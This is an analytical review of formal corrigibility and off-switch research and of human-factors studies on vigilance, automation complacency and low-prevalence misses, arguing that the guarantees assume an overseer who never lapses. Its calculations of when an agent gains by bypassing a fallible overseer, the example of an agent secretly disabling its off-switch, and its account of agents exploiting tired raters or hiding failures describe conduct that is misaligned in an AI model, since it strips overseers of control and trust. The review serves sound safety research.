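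The paper's algorithm has the agent maximise its reward subject to the three conditions. This works if the agent can check the conditions, but vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it directly. They suggest several approximations, including AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents that learn to spell out the consequences of their plans, and interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's inner workings) that detect lies. These all help a person who is paying attention, but they don't address the case where the person has stopped reading.

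### One lapse is enough to break the theorem

Carey and Everitt also consider changes in the person's preferences. They call a policy non-obstructive if it does at least as well as shutting down, whatever the person comes to want. Their Theorem 14 shows that an agent is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve the person's vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

In one direction, the proof shows that if the person has any chance of failing to request a warranted shutdown, then under some set of preferences the agent does arbitrarily worse than shutting down. The proof constructs these preferences by making the outcome as bad as necessary in exactly the cases that the person misses. Carey and Everitt therefore call the requirement of probability 1 strict and expect existing methods to fall short of it in some cases. They leave to future work the question of when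 a method comes close enough to be safe in practice. They also concede that shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical, so they define an alternative, shutdown alignment, in which the agent shuts down when it should without relying on a request.

The result looks less bleak if losses have a limit. Suppose every outcome is worth between −B and B. A lapse then costs at most 2B compared with shutting down. If lapses happen with probability q, the same steps as in the benefit proof give

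E[U] ≥ −2Bq

If B = 40 and the overseer lapses in one decision out of a hundred, the average cannot fall below −0.8 per decision. So the guarantee stays nearly intact when the overseer is nearly vigilant, but there is no guarantee unless someone can bound the damage.

### An agent that waits for anybody

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, asks how to make an agent defer even to a poor overseer. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues and lets the agent send messages. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights in the last column are an illustration for the folder example, where no outcome is worth more than 40 or less than −40:

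| Score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the person, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 163 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works | 83 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 82 |
| Low impact | A penalty, here 0 or 1, for changing how well other goals could still be met | 81 |
| Task | The value of the outcome to the person | 1 |

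The proof takes an agent that sometimes acts without asking or switches itself off, and replaces each such move with waiting. The deference score rises by 2, which is worth 2 × 163 = 326. In the worst case, the agent loses 2 × 82 on truthfulness, 81 on low impact and 2 × 40 on the task, a total of 325. Waiting therefore always scores higher, though with these weights by as little as 1. Similar arguments show that the best agent tells the truth and keeps its impact low. Waiting never disables the switch, so the switch stays available.

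The person's answer affects only the task score, and the other weights outweigh anything that score could add. So the agent waits for a toddler or someone who answers at random just as it waits for an expert. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the agent waits because it expects the answer to be useful. Nayebi states in slides for a 2026 workshop that this behaviour is optimal whatever the human player's policy.

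But this agent asks whenever it can, so on the server it would message the employee about every temporary file. Overman and Bayati give their agent a small penalty for asking, and Nayebi's has none. A design that makes deference independent of the overseer's quality therefore maximises the number of requests, which is how approval fatigue starts. Nayebi's multi-round version includes a "control meter" for the gradual loss of oversight, but the meter rises with the risk designers assign to the agent's actions. It does not account for a person scrutinising the fortieth request less than the first.

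### Corrigible and harmful, beneficial and incorrigible

Waiting preserves the human's ability to switch the agent off, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible without being net beneficial, or the reverse, and gives an example of each.

In the example of corrigibility without benefit, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves every request. The agent waits, tells the truth, receives approval and acts, so the result is always −2. The example violates caution as well as vigilance, because shutdown itself does harm, and even a perfect overseer could achieve only −1. Making shutdown worth 0 satisfies caution and isolates the overseer's role. A vigilant overseer then achieves 0, while one who approves everything still achieves −2.

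In the example of benefit without corrigibility, the action always has a small positive value and shutdown is worth 0. The agent disables the off-switch without telling the person, then acts. The person benefits, although the agent has violated nearly everything that corrigibility requires.

Nayebi connects the two properties by adding Carey and Everitt's conditions. If the overseer is vigilant and shutdown does no harm on average, an agent with the five scores achieves E[U] ≥ 0. Nayebi proves this by showing that the agent is obedient and then applying Carey and Everitt's benefit theorem. So the result about waiting holds for any overseer, but the result about benefit assumes one who, given what they know, never wrongly lets an action through.

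The paper calls these "mild human vigilance assumptions", and Nayebi kept the phrase in the workshop version of February 2026. The phrase is partly fair, since the overseer may be ignorant and may refuse too often, and the agent waits and does not lie. But Carey and Everitt call the same requirement strict, because it has to hold with probability 1. Bainbridge's night-shift operators would not have met it. Nayebi's abstract mentions net human benefit but not the condition on the overseer.

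Nayebi allows for errors by the agent but assumes that the overseer is always vigilant. If the agent has learned its scores imperfectly and plans imperfectly, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has too much impact grows at most in proportion to those errors, and the person's guaranteed minimum benefit falls in proportion. No term covers an overseer who sometimes lapses, though the −2Bq bound suggests that one would be easy to add for a single decision.

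The benefit result for many rounds is weaker still. It guarantees a non-negative benefit only if the average task value in the worst safe round is at least B, the most any round can be worth. Taken literally, this requires every safe round to be worth the maximum, and the formula then permits no error by the agent.

### How unreliable can the overseer be?

Vigilance is sufficient for benefit but not necessary, so an overseer can fall short of it and still do good. A small calculation shows how far short. Suppose an agent proposes an action that is good with probability 0.95, worth +1, and bad with probability 0.05, worth −40. The overseer has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, as in the model of Wängberg and colleagues. If the agent always waits for the answer, the expected value is

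0.95(1 − f) − 0.05 × 40 × m = 0.95(1 − f) − 2m

With no false alarms, a perfectly obedient agent does net harm once its overseer misses more than 47.5 per cent of bad actions (m > 0.475). In a thousand requests, about 950 are good and 50 are bad. If the overseer misses 30 of the bad ones, the loss of 1,200 exceeds the gain of 950.

Below that threshold, obedience produces a net gain. An overseer who misses three bad actions in ten is far from vigilant, but the company still gains 0.35 per request. The threshold falls as the loss grows, to 4.75 per cent when the loss is 400 instead of 40 and to under half a per cent when it is 4,000. False alarms also lower the threshold, which is 38 per cent at the original loss of 40 if the overseer refuses a fifth of the good actions. Only experiments can show whether real miss rates come near these figures.

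Above the threshold, the outcome depends on the agent's design. The robot in the off-switch game would switch itself off, because that is worth 0 and waiting is worth less. Nayebi's agent loses points for switching itself off, so it keeps asking and keeps receiving approvals that do harm.

In this case the agent has no reason to bypass the overseer, because acting alone is worth 0.95 − 2 = −1.05. If the loss is 10 instead of 40, acting alone is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is better than switching off. The agent's incentive to keep the switch is the value of waiting minus 0.45:

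0.5(1 − m) − 0.95f

The term 0.5(1 − m) is the loss that the overseer prevents by stopping bad actions, and 0.95f is the gain that the overseer forgoes by stopping good ones. An overseer who approves everything has m = 1 and f = 0, so the incentive is exactly zero, as it was in the folder example. Misses alone never make it negative. Wrong presses do, and an overseer who misses more can afford fewer of them:

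| Miss rate (m) | False-alarm rate above which bypassing pays (f) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 1 | 0% |

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an irrational human weakens the off-switch game's deference result. The effect depends on the kind of error the human makes. An employee who approves every action exposes the company to harm but gives the agent no positive reason to disable the switch. The agent does have a reason to disable it if the employee approves nine in ten bad actions and also refuses one in fifteen good ones.

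The calculation assumes that the agent knows m and f. If the overseer's true rates are m = 0.9 and f = 0.03, the agent should keep asking, since the incentive to ask is about +0.02. An agent that overestimates f at 0.10 calculates an incentive of −0.045 and bypasses the overseer, even though asking is still slightly worthwhile.

It also assumes a single decision, so m and f cannot change. Suppose that, with the original loss of 40 and no false alarms, an employee misses 20 per cent of bad actions in the morning and 70 per cent in the afternoon. Each request is then worth 0.55 in the morning and −0.45 in the afternoon. An agent that relied on the day's average miss rate of 45 per cent would expect a gain of 0.05 per request and keep asking all afternoon.

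## Which safety papers use human-factors research

The miss and false-alarm rates in the calculations above were assumptions. Human-factors researchers have measured how often people miss things when they supervise machines, so corrigibility researchers could have used those measurements, or at least cited them as a reason for caution. It is worth checking whether each paper allows for errors by the overseer, cites research on people who supervise machines, and proposes a way to measure how reliable an overseer is.

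Most of the formal papers discussed so far allow for an unreliable overseer in some form, but far fewer cite human-factors research.

### What the formal papers cite

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the most vivid example of an unfit overseer, the toddler in the self-driving car, but their paper cites no studies of people supervising machines. Of its 13 references, six are technical works on AI, four belong to the public debate about AI risk (including a 1951 radio lecture by Alan Turing), and three come from economics and management. The closest to such a study is a 1975 management article by Steven Kerr about organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. They cite it for an analogy in which the company stands for the human and the employee for the robot, so it concerns the robot's incentives, not the overseer's attention.

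Carey and Everitt, who made vigilance a formal condition, list 41 references, mostly on causal models, agents' incentives and earlier proposals for human control. Again, none is a human-factors study. The closest is a retrospective on a US defence research programme in explainable AI, which they cite for tools that might detect an AI's lies. They recognise that supervision can fail for practical reasons, and borrow the phrase "absent supervision" from an earlier set of AI safety test problems for situations where nobody is watching the agent.

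None of Nayebi's 29 references concerns people supervising machines. Nayebi remarks on robustness to "imperfect humans", but these come from the model of Wängberg and colleagues, in which the human chooses correctly with a fixed probability. Nayebi names four limitations of the framework, none of which is the overseer's reliability: measuring honesty and impact over long tasks, setting the weights automatically, handling open-ended sets of actions, and fitting the guarantees to public policy. Nayebi concludes that the remaining safety challenge is the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the five scores accurately. This holds for the result about waiting, but the result about benefit also needs an overseer who never wrongly lets an action through, which better scores cannot provide.

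The three reference lists have 83 entries between them, with some overlap. The absence of human-factors work from these lists doesn't show that the researchers were unaware of it, and a short workshop paper cannot cite everything. But the models also leave out human-factors findings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues vary the overseer's error parameter β over a range and do not estimate it from data, and none of the three papers includes an overseer who gets worse with time on watch. Someone who had started from Bainbridge's or Mackworth's work would probably have included that decline early.

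Papers that use human-factors research can also neglect the work on corrigibility. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. Their 160 references include Bainbridge, Mica Endsley's work on how operators lose track of an automated system, and Raja Parasuraman's on how people monitor automation, but no formal paper on corrigibility.

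The earlier *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) examines what has to be true of a person for their oversight to work. The table lists these two papers alongside the three formal ones.

| Work | Allows for overseer error? | Cites research on people supervising machines? | Proposes to measure the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Yes, random errors that become rarer as the stakes rise | No (13 references) | No |
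| Carey and Everitt | Yes, as a failure of vigilance | No (41 references) | No, but they call for work on when existing methods can ensure vigilance |
| Nayebi | Yes for the result about waiting, no for the result about benefit | No (29 references) | No, the error terms describe only the agent |
| Sterz and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including work on automation bias | They set out four conditions that an overseer has to meet |
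| Mitchell and colleagues | Yes, it is their main subject | Yes (160 references) | Yes, for example by planting known errors and counting how many the person catches |

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues come from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask when a person can be relied on to do that. Their answer has four parts:

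- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives them only a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which risk is imminent and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

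These conditions help show how responsibility is divided between the agent and the employee in the folder example. An obedient agent gives the employee causal power, because the employee's refusal stops the deletion. An honest agent contributes to epistemic access, though the employee also needs to know what the files are for. The agent's obedience cannot give the employee self-control or fitting intentions. The off-switch game assumes that its rational person, who always acts on their own preferences, has both.

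Self-control is the condition most closely connected with vigilance research. Sterz and colleagues count the ability to keep paying attention as part of it, and give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The lapse would come from the job, which people cannot do well for long, rather than from a fault in the person's character.

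A company could meet Carey and Everitt's standard for overseers and fail Sterz and colleagues' standard, or the reverse. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition requires so little knowledge that an employee can count as vigilant while approving requests without knowing which of them are harmful. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, that employee lacks epistemic access, because they do not know when a risk is imminent. But Sterz and colleagues require only sufficient knowledge and control, whereas Carey and Everitt's theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

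Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A well-meaning employee who was ineffective because the job made attention impossible is therefore not morally responsible for the lost contracts. An organisation that appoints an overseer mainly so that somebody is accountable may then get neither effective oversight nor accountability.

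They are not wholly pessimistic, and cite cases in which operators caught errors made by automated systems. They also cite work on designs in which the machine offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine proceeds without asking. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they chose from such a set. The design resembles the best strategy in Garber and colleagues' game, where the AI runs one kind of code without asking and asks about the other.

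Legislators have already adopted some of this vocabulary. Sterz and colleagues test their account against Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects overseers to be able to stay alert to automation bias. The Act therefore mentions a failure that the models in the three formal papers leave out, but mentioning it does not make people better at avoiding it.

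### Oversight that wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people need attention, domain knowledge and critical judgement to supervise an agent, and that long use of automated systems weakens all three. This extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, whose overseers, unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, also produce the data from which the next system will learn.

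The addition depends on how several meanings of "human in the loop" have merged. Mitchell and colleagues trace three. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential acts; and in machine learning, to supply feedback the system learns from. Someone who uses an AI agent today may do all three with one click on an approve button, and is usually also the customer who wants the job finished.

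A developer might treat approvals as evidence that the agent did well. But while an alert employee reads a plan and sometimes withholds approval, a tired one approves anything that sounds fluent. Training on the tired employee's approvals rewards whatever makes approval easy, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those habits make each round of oversight worse than the last. Mitchell and colleagues describe the human rater as a potential weak point in the reward channel that the system can learn to exploit even if no developer intends it.

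A small calculation shows how quickly the signal disappears. Let the agent earn 1 for each approval and 0 for each refusal. A good action then earns 1 − f on average, where f is the false-alarm rate, and a harmful action earns m, the miss rate. The advantage of behaving well is

1 − f − m

For an alert employee with m = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the advantage is 0.85. If fatigue raises m to 0.9, the advantage falls to 0.05, and the agent does better by taking a harmful shortcut that raises its reward by more than 0.05 in some other way. If the employee approves everything, the advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about harm from the approvals, so it gets no evidence that deleting the contracts was a mistake.

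Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent able to predict what the employee is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to hide bad behaviour. They cite work in which agents concealed failures, for instance by making up files or presenting unsupported results.

The evidence for the whole cycle is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop and report no experiment that follows it from tired approvals to a changed agent. They cite studies of its parts instead. In one, flattering chatbots agreed with users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted them more. In another, on real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, users gave favourable ratings to conversations that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. Both studies concern chat, and approving an agent's actions may differ from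 rating answers. A developer can also break the cycle by training on the judgements of rested raters who have no stake in finishing the job.

Some developers now rely less on human ratings and more on ratings from another AI system. That would reduce the influence of careless approvals, but Mitchell and colleagues see it as a further loss, since human feedback then does less to correct the model.

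The claim that supervising agents weakens the supervisor's abilities also rests partly on studies of related activities. Mitchell and colleagues cite, among others, a study of endoscopists who had worked with AI assistance and one of people writing essays with a language model, whose brain activity showed less connectivity. Neither group was approving an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This is a reasonable argument for expecting a heavier load on the user, but it is not a measurement of that load.

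Mitchell and colleagues are more persuasive about who oversees AI systems at present. Companies that sell chatbots tell users to check important answers, and companies that sell agents have the agents ask users for approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite Anthropic's engineering post on a safer way to skip permissions as a source on approval fatigue, so at least one leading laboratory has acknowledged the problem in print. But they think the companies' guidance on human oversight still overlooks what users need. In their account, Anthropic's guidance on trustworthy agents stresses what users tell the agent at the start and the agent's own decisions to bring them back in. The second is demanding, because the agent has to recognise when a person is needed.

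### The defence that the models concern only the agent

The simplest reason formal papers leave out the human overseer is that they address a different question. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, quotes a lecture in which Turing imagined keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". The paper analyzes whether the machine would allow this and leaves the choice of moments to the person.

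*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of research on the risks of AI with human-level abilities or beyond, shows how established this division was. It describes corrigibility as whether an agent will cooperate with people who try to fix a mistake in its design, and lists it among seven groups of problems found in several research agendas. Of the others, intelligibility is closest to the overseer, since it is about how to build agents whose decisions people can understand. Both concern what the agent must do or be like, and neither covers whether people will notice the mistake in the first place.

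It makes sense to study an agent's incentives separately from the overseer's reliability, because an agent that resists correction defeats even an excellent overseer. Soares and colleagues offered their shutdown button as a small formal test case, not a design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deliberately simple model that stands in for many complicated situations.

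However, the defence works only for some results. It works for utility indifference, which removes the agent's interest in the button whoever holds it, and for Nayebi's proof that the agent waits. It does not work for the off-switch game, where the agent's incentive is calculated from the person's behaviour, so a question about the agent's incentives is also a question about the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person who chooses at random to lightning, which can also switch a robot off but which the robot has no reason to stay exposed to.

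A theorem about whether an AI waits for its overseer doesn't show whether waiting helps. But Nayebi's paper and Carey and Everitt's paper also prove that the person benefits, and those proofs depend on a premise about the overseer that needs evidence.

If the feedback argument is right, the separation has another weakness, because the agent's incentives depend partly on past overseers. Nayebi suggests taking the task score from ordinary training on human or AI ratings and measuring deference by other means. Careless approvals could then distort the agent's idea of which actions are useful without changing its habit of waiting. The robot that Milli and colleagues describe is more vulnerable to such errors because it learns what the person wants from their orders. Unless its model of the person allowed for fatigue, it would treat a tired employee's instructions as evidence that the company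 does not mind losing folders.

### The defence that an ideal overseer is the best case

Another reason to assume a flawless overseer is that it makes negative results stronger. If a design fails even when the person makes no mistakes, the person isn't at fault, and we shouldn't expect a real employee to rescue it. Carey's faulty robot had a negative expected result however well the person played, so better training for the overseer could not have helped. Garber and colleagues also assumed a perfectly rational person, to show that a well-meaning AI may bypass the off-switch even when nobody has made a mistake.

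Such results usually apply to worse overseers too, since an AI that has reason to bypass a flawless person will normally have more reason to bypass a careless one. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information can lead the AI to ask less often, so an overseer who knows less may get more questions. A perfect overseer is therefore the best case for the outcome, but not always for how much the AI defers.

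The defence is much weaker for positive results. A proof that a design works with an ideal overseer sets an upper limit on how well it can work with a real one. In the folder example, deleting at once was worth 5 and asking a rational employee was worth 9, so the off-switch added 4. If the employee misses half of the harmful requests and refuses a tenth of the good ones, asking is worth 8.1 − 2 = 6.1, so the off-switch adds only 1.1, about a quarter as much. If the same employee misses 80 per cent of the harmful requests, asking is worth 8.1 − 3.2 = 4.9, slightly less than deleting at once. Analysing only the ideal case would not show this, because the upper limit is the same for every employee.

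Adding random error does not fix the problem if the errors become rarer as the stakes grow, as the noisily rational overseer's do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues seem aware that more is needed, since they suggest further research on designing robots that behave well across a whole class of human policies. A class that included the behavior of an employee who approves nine in ten harmful requests would be a severe test, and the experimental literature is the natural place to look for policies to include.

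### The defence that a corrigible AI would help its overseer

One reply is that corrigibility, properly understood, already covers unreliable overseers. Soares and colleagues also wanted the system to repair broken safety measures or report them. Their examples were things like shutdown buttons, but an employee who approves requests without reading them is arguably a broken safety measure too. An agent that interpreted the requirement this way would notice an overseer giving thirty approvals in two minutes and report it.

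Carey and Everitt's definition requires the agent to ensure the person's vigilance. They similarly describe a common hope that advanced AI agents will help people give correct instructions and then follow them.

An agent that honestly volunteers information would help a good deal with overseers' ignorance and mode confusion. It can report that it is already deleting files, that no other copy of a folder exists, or that a colleague edited the folder yesterday. People make many supervision errors because nobody gave them the relevant fact, and such an agent could tell them far more than the automatic controllers in the plants Bainbridge described.

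But existing methods do not reliably produce such an agent. Carey and Everitt review causal indifference, a refinement of utility indifference in which the agent prepares for a shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether it comes. They observe that this method gives the agent no incentive to inform the person properly. In one sense this is by design, because informing the person is a way of influencing the instruction.

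Nayebi's truthfulness score has a similar gap. An agent that sends no messages has sent no false ones, so it earns the full score. Only the task score could favour a useful warning over silence, and it has the lowest weight. If designers learn that score from past approvals, it may favour messages that get approved quickly. A true sentence such as "nobody has opened this folder since March" can get quick approval while leaving out the contracts.

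A second difficulty is that people need an off-switch most when something is wrong with the agent, and the fault that leads it to propose a harmful action can also keep it from warning anyone. Even a helpful agent will not warn anyone about a folder it has mistaken for junk. Bainbridge raised the same problem about alarms, which need somebody to notice when they fail.

The faster an agent thinks, the more its overseer depends on the agent's own account of its reasoning. Everitt and colleagues report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an advanced AI might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. They add that this would make the system very hard for people to control. Nobody can read that much reasoning, so the overseer would see a summary written by the agent.

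A warning helps only if the employee reads it, and it arrives through the same channel as the thirty requests before it. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about explanations in general. They argue that people seldom engage with every detail, that explanations can increase unearned trust in the system, and that understanding them takes abilities that heavy use of AI may weaken. A conscientious agent that sends more messages could tire its overseer further.

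An agent could avoid the problem by acting on its doubts about the employee instead of reporting them to the employee. It might stop work after the thirtieth quick approval and wait for a colleague to check. That would be corrigible by any of the definitions so far, provided that stopping does no harm. But the agent or its designer would need to know how reliable a person's thirtieth decision is compared with the first, and how much reliability a break or a second reader restores. The off-switch game, Carey and Everitt's conditions and Nayebi's five scores cannot provide those figures, which have to come from experiments on people.

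## Experiments on watching for rare failures

Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how often people on watch miss what they are watching for. None of the classic experiments involved an AI agent, so their miss rates do not transfer directly to an employee approving an agent's deletions. But the experiments show which conditions make misses more common, and so whether people err in the way the formal models assume.

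### Mackworth's clock

The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces Norman Mackworth's research to 1943, when the British Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth replaced the radar with a blank clock face, around which a single hand moved in small, equal steps and occasionally took a larger one. Participants watched for two hours and reported the larger steps.

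Detections fell by a moderate 10 to 15 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes.

Mackworth also tested ways to prevent this decline in attention. Klein and Feltmate (2025), who review 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. Urging people to be especially attentive was the only measure that had no effect. A company that responds to a bad deletion by reminding its employee to read each request carefully is relying on that same measure.

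### Watching a machine while doing something else

Mackworth's participants had one task and no automation to rely on. Raja Parasuraman and other psychologists at the Catholic University of America studied people who supervised automation while doing other work, which is closer to the employee's situation.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults did three tasks at once on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a gauge drifted from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the fault, lit a red warning light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light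 stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press the correct key.

For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, 14 of 16 for some and 9 of 16 for the others. For the remaining participants, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also that they should focus on the other two jobs.

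Both groups had detected faults at similar, high rates when they did all three jobs by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first block with the computer. In each of the eleven later blocks, the group whose computer kept changing did better. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the other group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The group with the unchanging computer then improved but never caught up.

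People checked the unchanging computer about equally well whether it caught 88 per cent of the faults or 56 per cent, with no significant difference between the two. The experiment therefore does not support the common claim that people check a machine less the more reliable it is. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected constancy to matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. But both computers were poor by the standards of a useful product, since even the better one missed two faults every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could also limit performance with machines that are 99 to 100 per cent reliable, which is plausible but outside the range they tested.

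*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gives a fuller account, with 40 participants in two experiments, the first of which appears to be the one above. The gap between the groups opened after about 20 minutes. When people had only the computer to supervise, they detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. So the participants could see the faults, but missed them because their attention was on the joystick and the fuel, much as the employee's attention is on the work that the agent's messages interrupt.

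Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) also found an effect of time. Their participants detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes, but those who then did the automated job by hand for ten minutes detected significantly more once it was automated again. We would expect this if, as Bainbridge argued, people understand a process by acting on it.

### When the target is rare

A second group of experiments asks participants to search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, and varies the share of pictures that contain one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known of these studies in 2005. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in their artificial baggage-screening task rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

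The low-prevalence effect is large and robust. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of the pictures or fewer. The effect also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers, too, are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

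Outside the laboratory, targets are usually much rarer than in these experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every thousand women screened in North America. A well-made agent might propose harmful actions even less often.

In Mackworth's experiment, the larger step of the clock hand was over in a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. In these experiments, an X-ray stays on the screen until the screener moves on, and people still miss rare targets. Giving an overseer unlimited time to decide whether to use an off-switch therefore would not remove the problem.

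### Three explanations

One explanation for why people miss more as time passes or as failures become rarer is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. Consistent with this, people doing these uneventful tasks have raised levels of adrenaline and report that the work is demanding. Another explanation is under-stimulation, in which a monotonous task makes people less alert and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 per cent of pictures, and they conclude, as their title puts it, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

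The third explanation is that watchers come to require stronger evidence before reporting a target, without any failure of attention. In signal detection theory, a watcher sees evidence that is more or less suspicious and reports anything above some threshold. If there are few targets, a sensible person sets a higher threshold. Someone new to the task may also overestimate how many targets there will be, and report less as they learn that there are fewer. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account of the decline over time.

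The threshold for refusing a request can greatly affect how many harmful requests an employee approves, even if the employee's eyesight and effort stay the same. Suppose that harmful requests look, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious to the employee than harmless ones, and that wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad. If half of all requests are harmful, the threshold that minimises errors lets 16 per cent of the harmful ones through. If one in a hundred is harmful, the best threshold lets 90 per cent of the harmful ones through, and the employee refuses only about one harmless request in 2,000.

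Researchers have argued for sixty years about how much of the decline over time is a change of threshold and how much is a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found only a threshold change, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority.

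Thomson and colleagues later objected that many of these losses could be illusory. People raise hardly any false alarms in easy tasks, so a stricter threshold lowers detections but can barely lower false alarms, and this appears in the statistics as a loss of sensitivity. The researchers asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and, for one group, added animals without four legs to provoke more false alarms. In the responses to those confusable words and the true targets, the threshold still became stricter over time, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

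Fraulini and colleagues disputed this argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far to reject sensitivity loss entirely, though recent estimates of the loss are small. In a study from their own laboratory, a sensitivity score fell from about 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When other researchers reanalysed a large set of data from the same kind of test, the evidence for lost sensitivity was replaced by evidence for lapses, periods when people did not respond. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to act together, in proportions that depend on the task.

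The dispute matters for corrigibility mainly because wrong refusals give an agent a reason to bypass its overseer, while misses alone do not. A stricter threshold for refusing makes wrong refusals rarer, but a loss of sensitivity could increase misses without reducing wrong refusals.

### Is it a mistake to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study human supervision of machines, object to treating a missed failure as proof of "complacency". Attention spent on a reliable machine is not available for anything else, so a person who checks it only occasionally may be dividing their time as well as possible, even though they will sometimes miss a failure between checks. Moray and Inagaki argue that to show complacency, researchers have to work out the best possible rate of checking and show that the person fell below it.

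In the server example, suppose that opening a folder and reading its contents is a loss of 0.1 to the employee, on the scale where losing the contracts is a loss of 40, and that reading always reveals any contracts inside. Reading is then worthwhile only if more than one request in 400 is harmful. If the agent makes harmful requests less often than that, the employee does best to approve everything unread, and every harmful request gets through.

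*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best pattern of checks for a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. In that setting, the best pattern was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. Compared with this pattern, people who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, which seems to support the complacency explanation. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

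This objection shows that the operator isn't to blame, but it does much less to defend the assumption of a reliable overseer, because an employee who rationally leaves requests unread misses the same contracts as a lazy one.

The employee also needs evidence that the agent is good enough to leave unchecked, and an afternoon of reading its requests does not provide enough. Thirty harmless requests in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a harmful rate of nearly one in ten. Ruling out a rate above one in 400 takes about 1,200 harmless requests, each checked properly, and the result holds only as long as the agent keeps doing the same sort of work.

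### From the laboratory to the job

Other critics doubt that a decline found in dull laboratory tasks carries over to real work. Klein and Feltmate share some of this worry. Researchers need many false alarms to measure sensitivity well, so they design tasks that provoke them or ask for a confidence rating after each response. Both methods make the experiment less like the radar room, where false alarms were few. Experience also matters, since some experiments with pilots and airport screeners found a much smaller decline among experts, and occasionally none.

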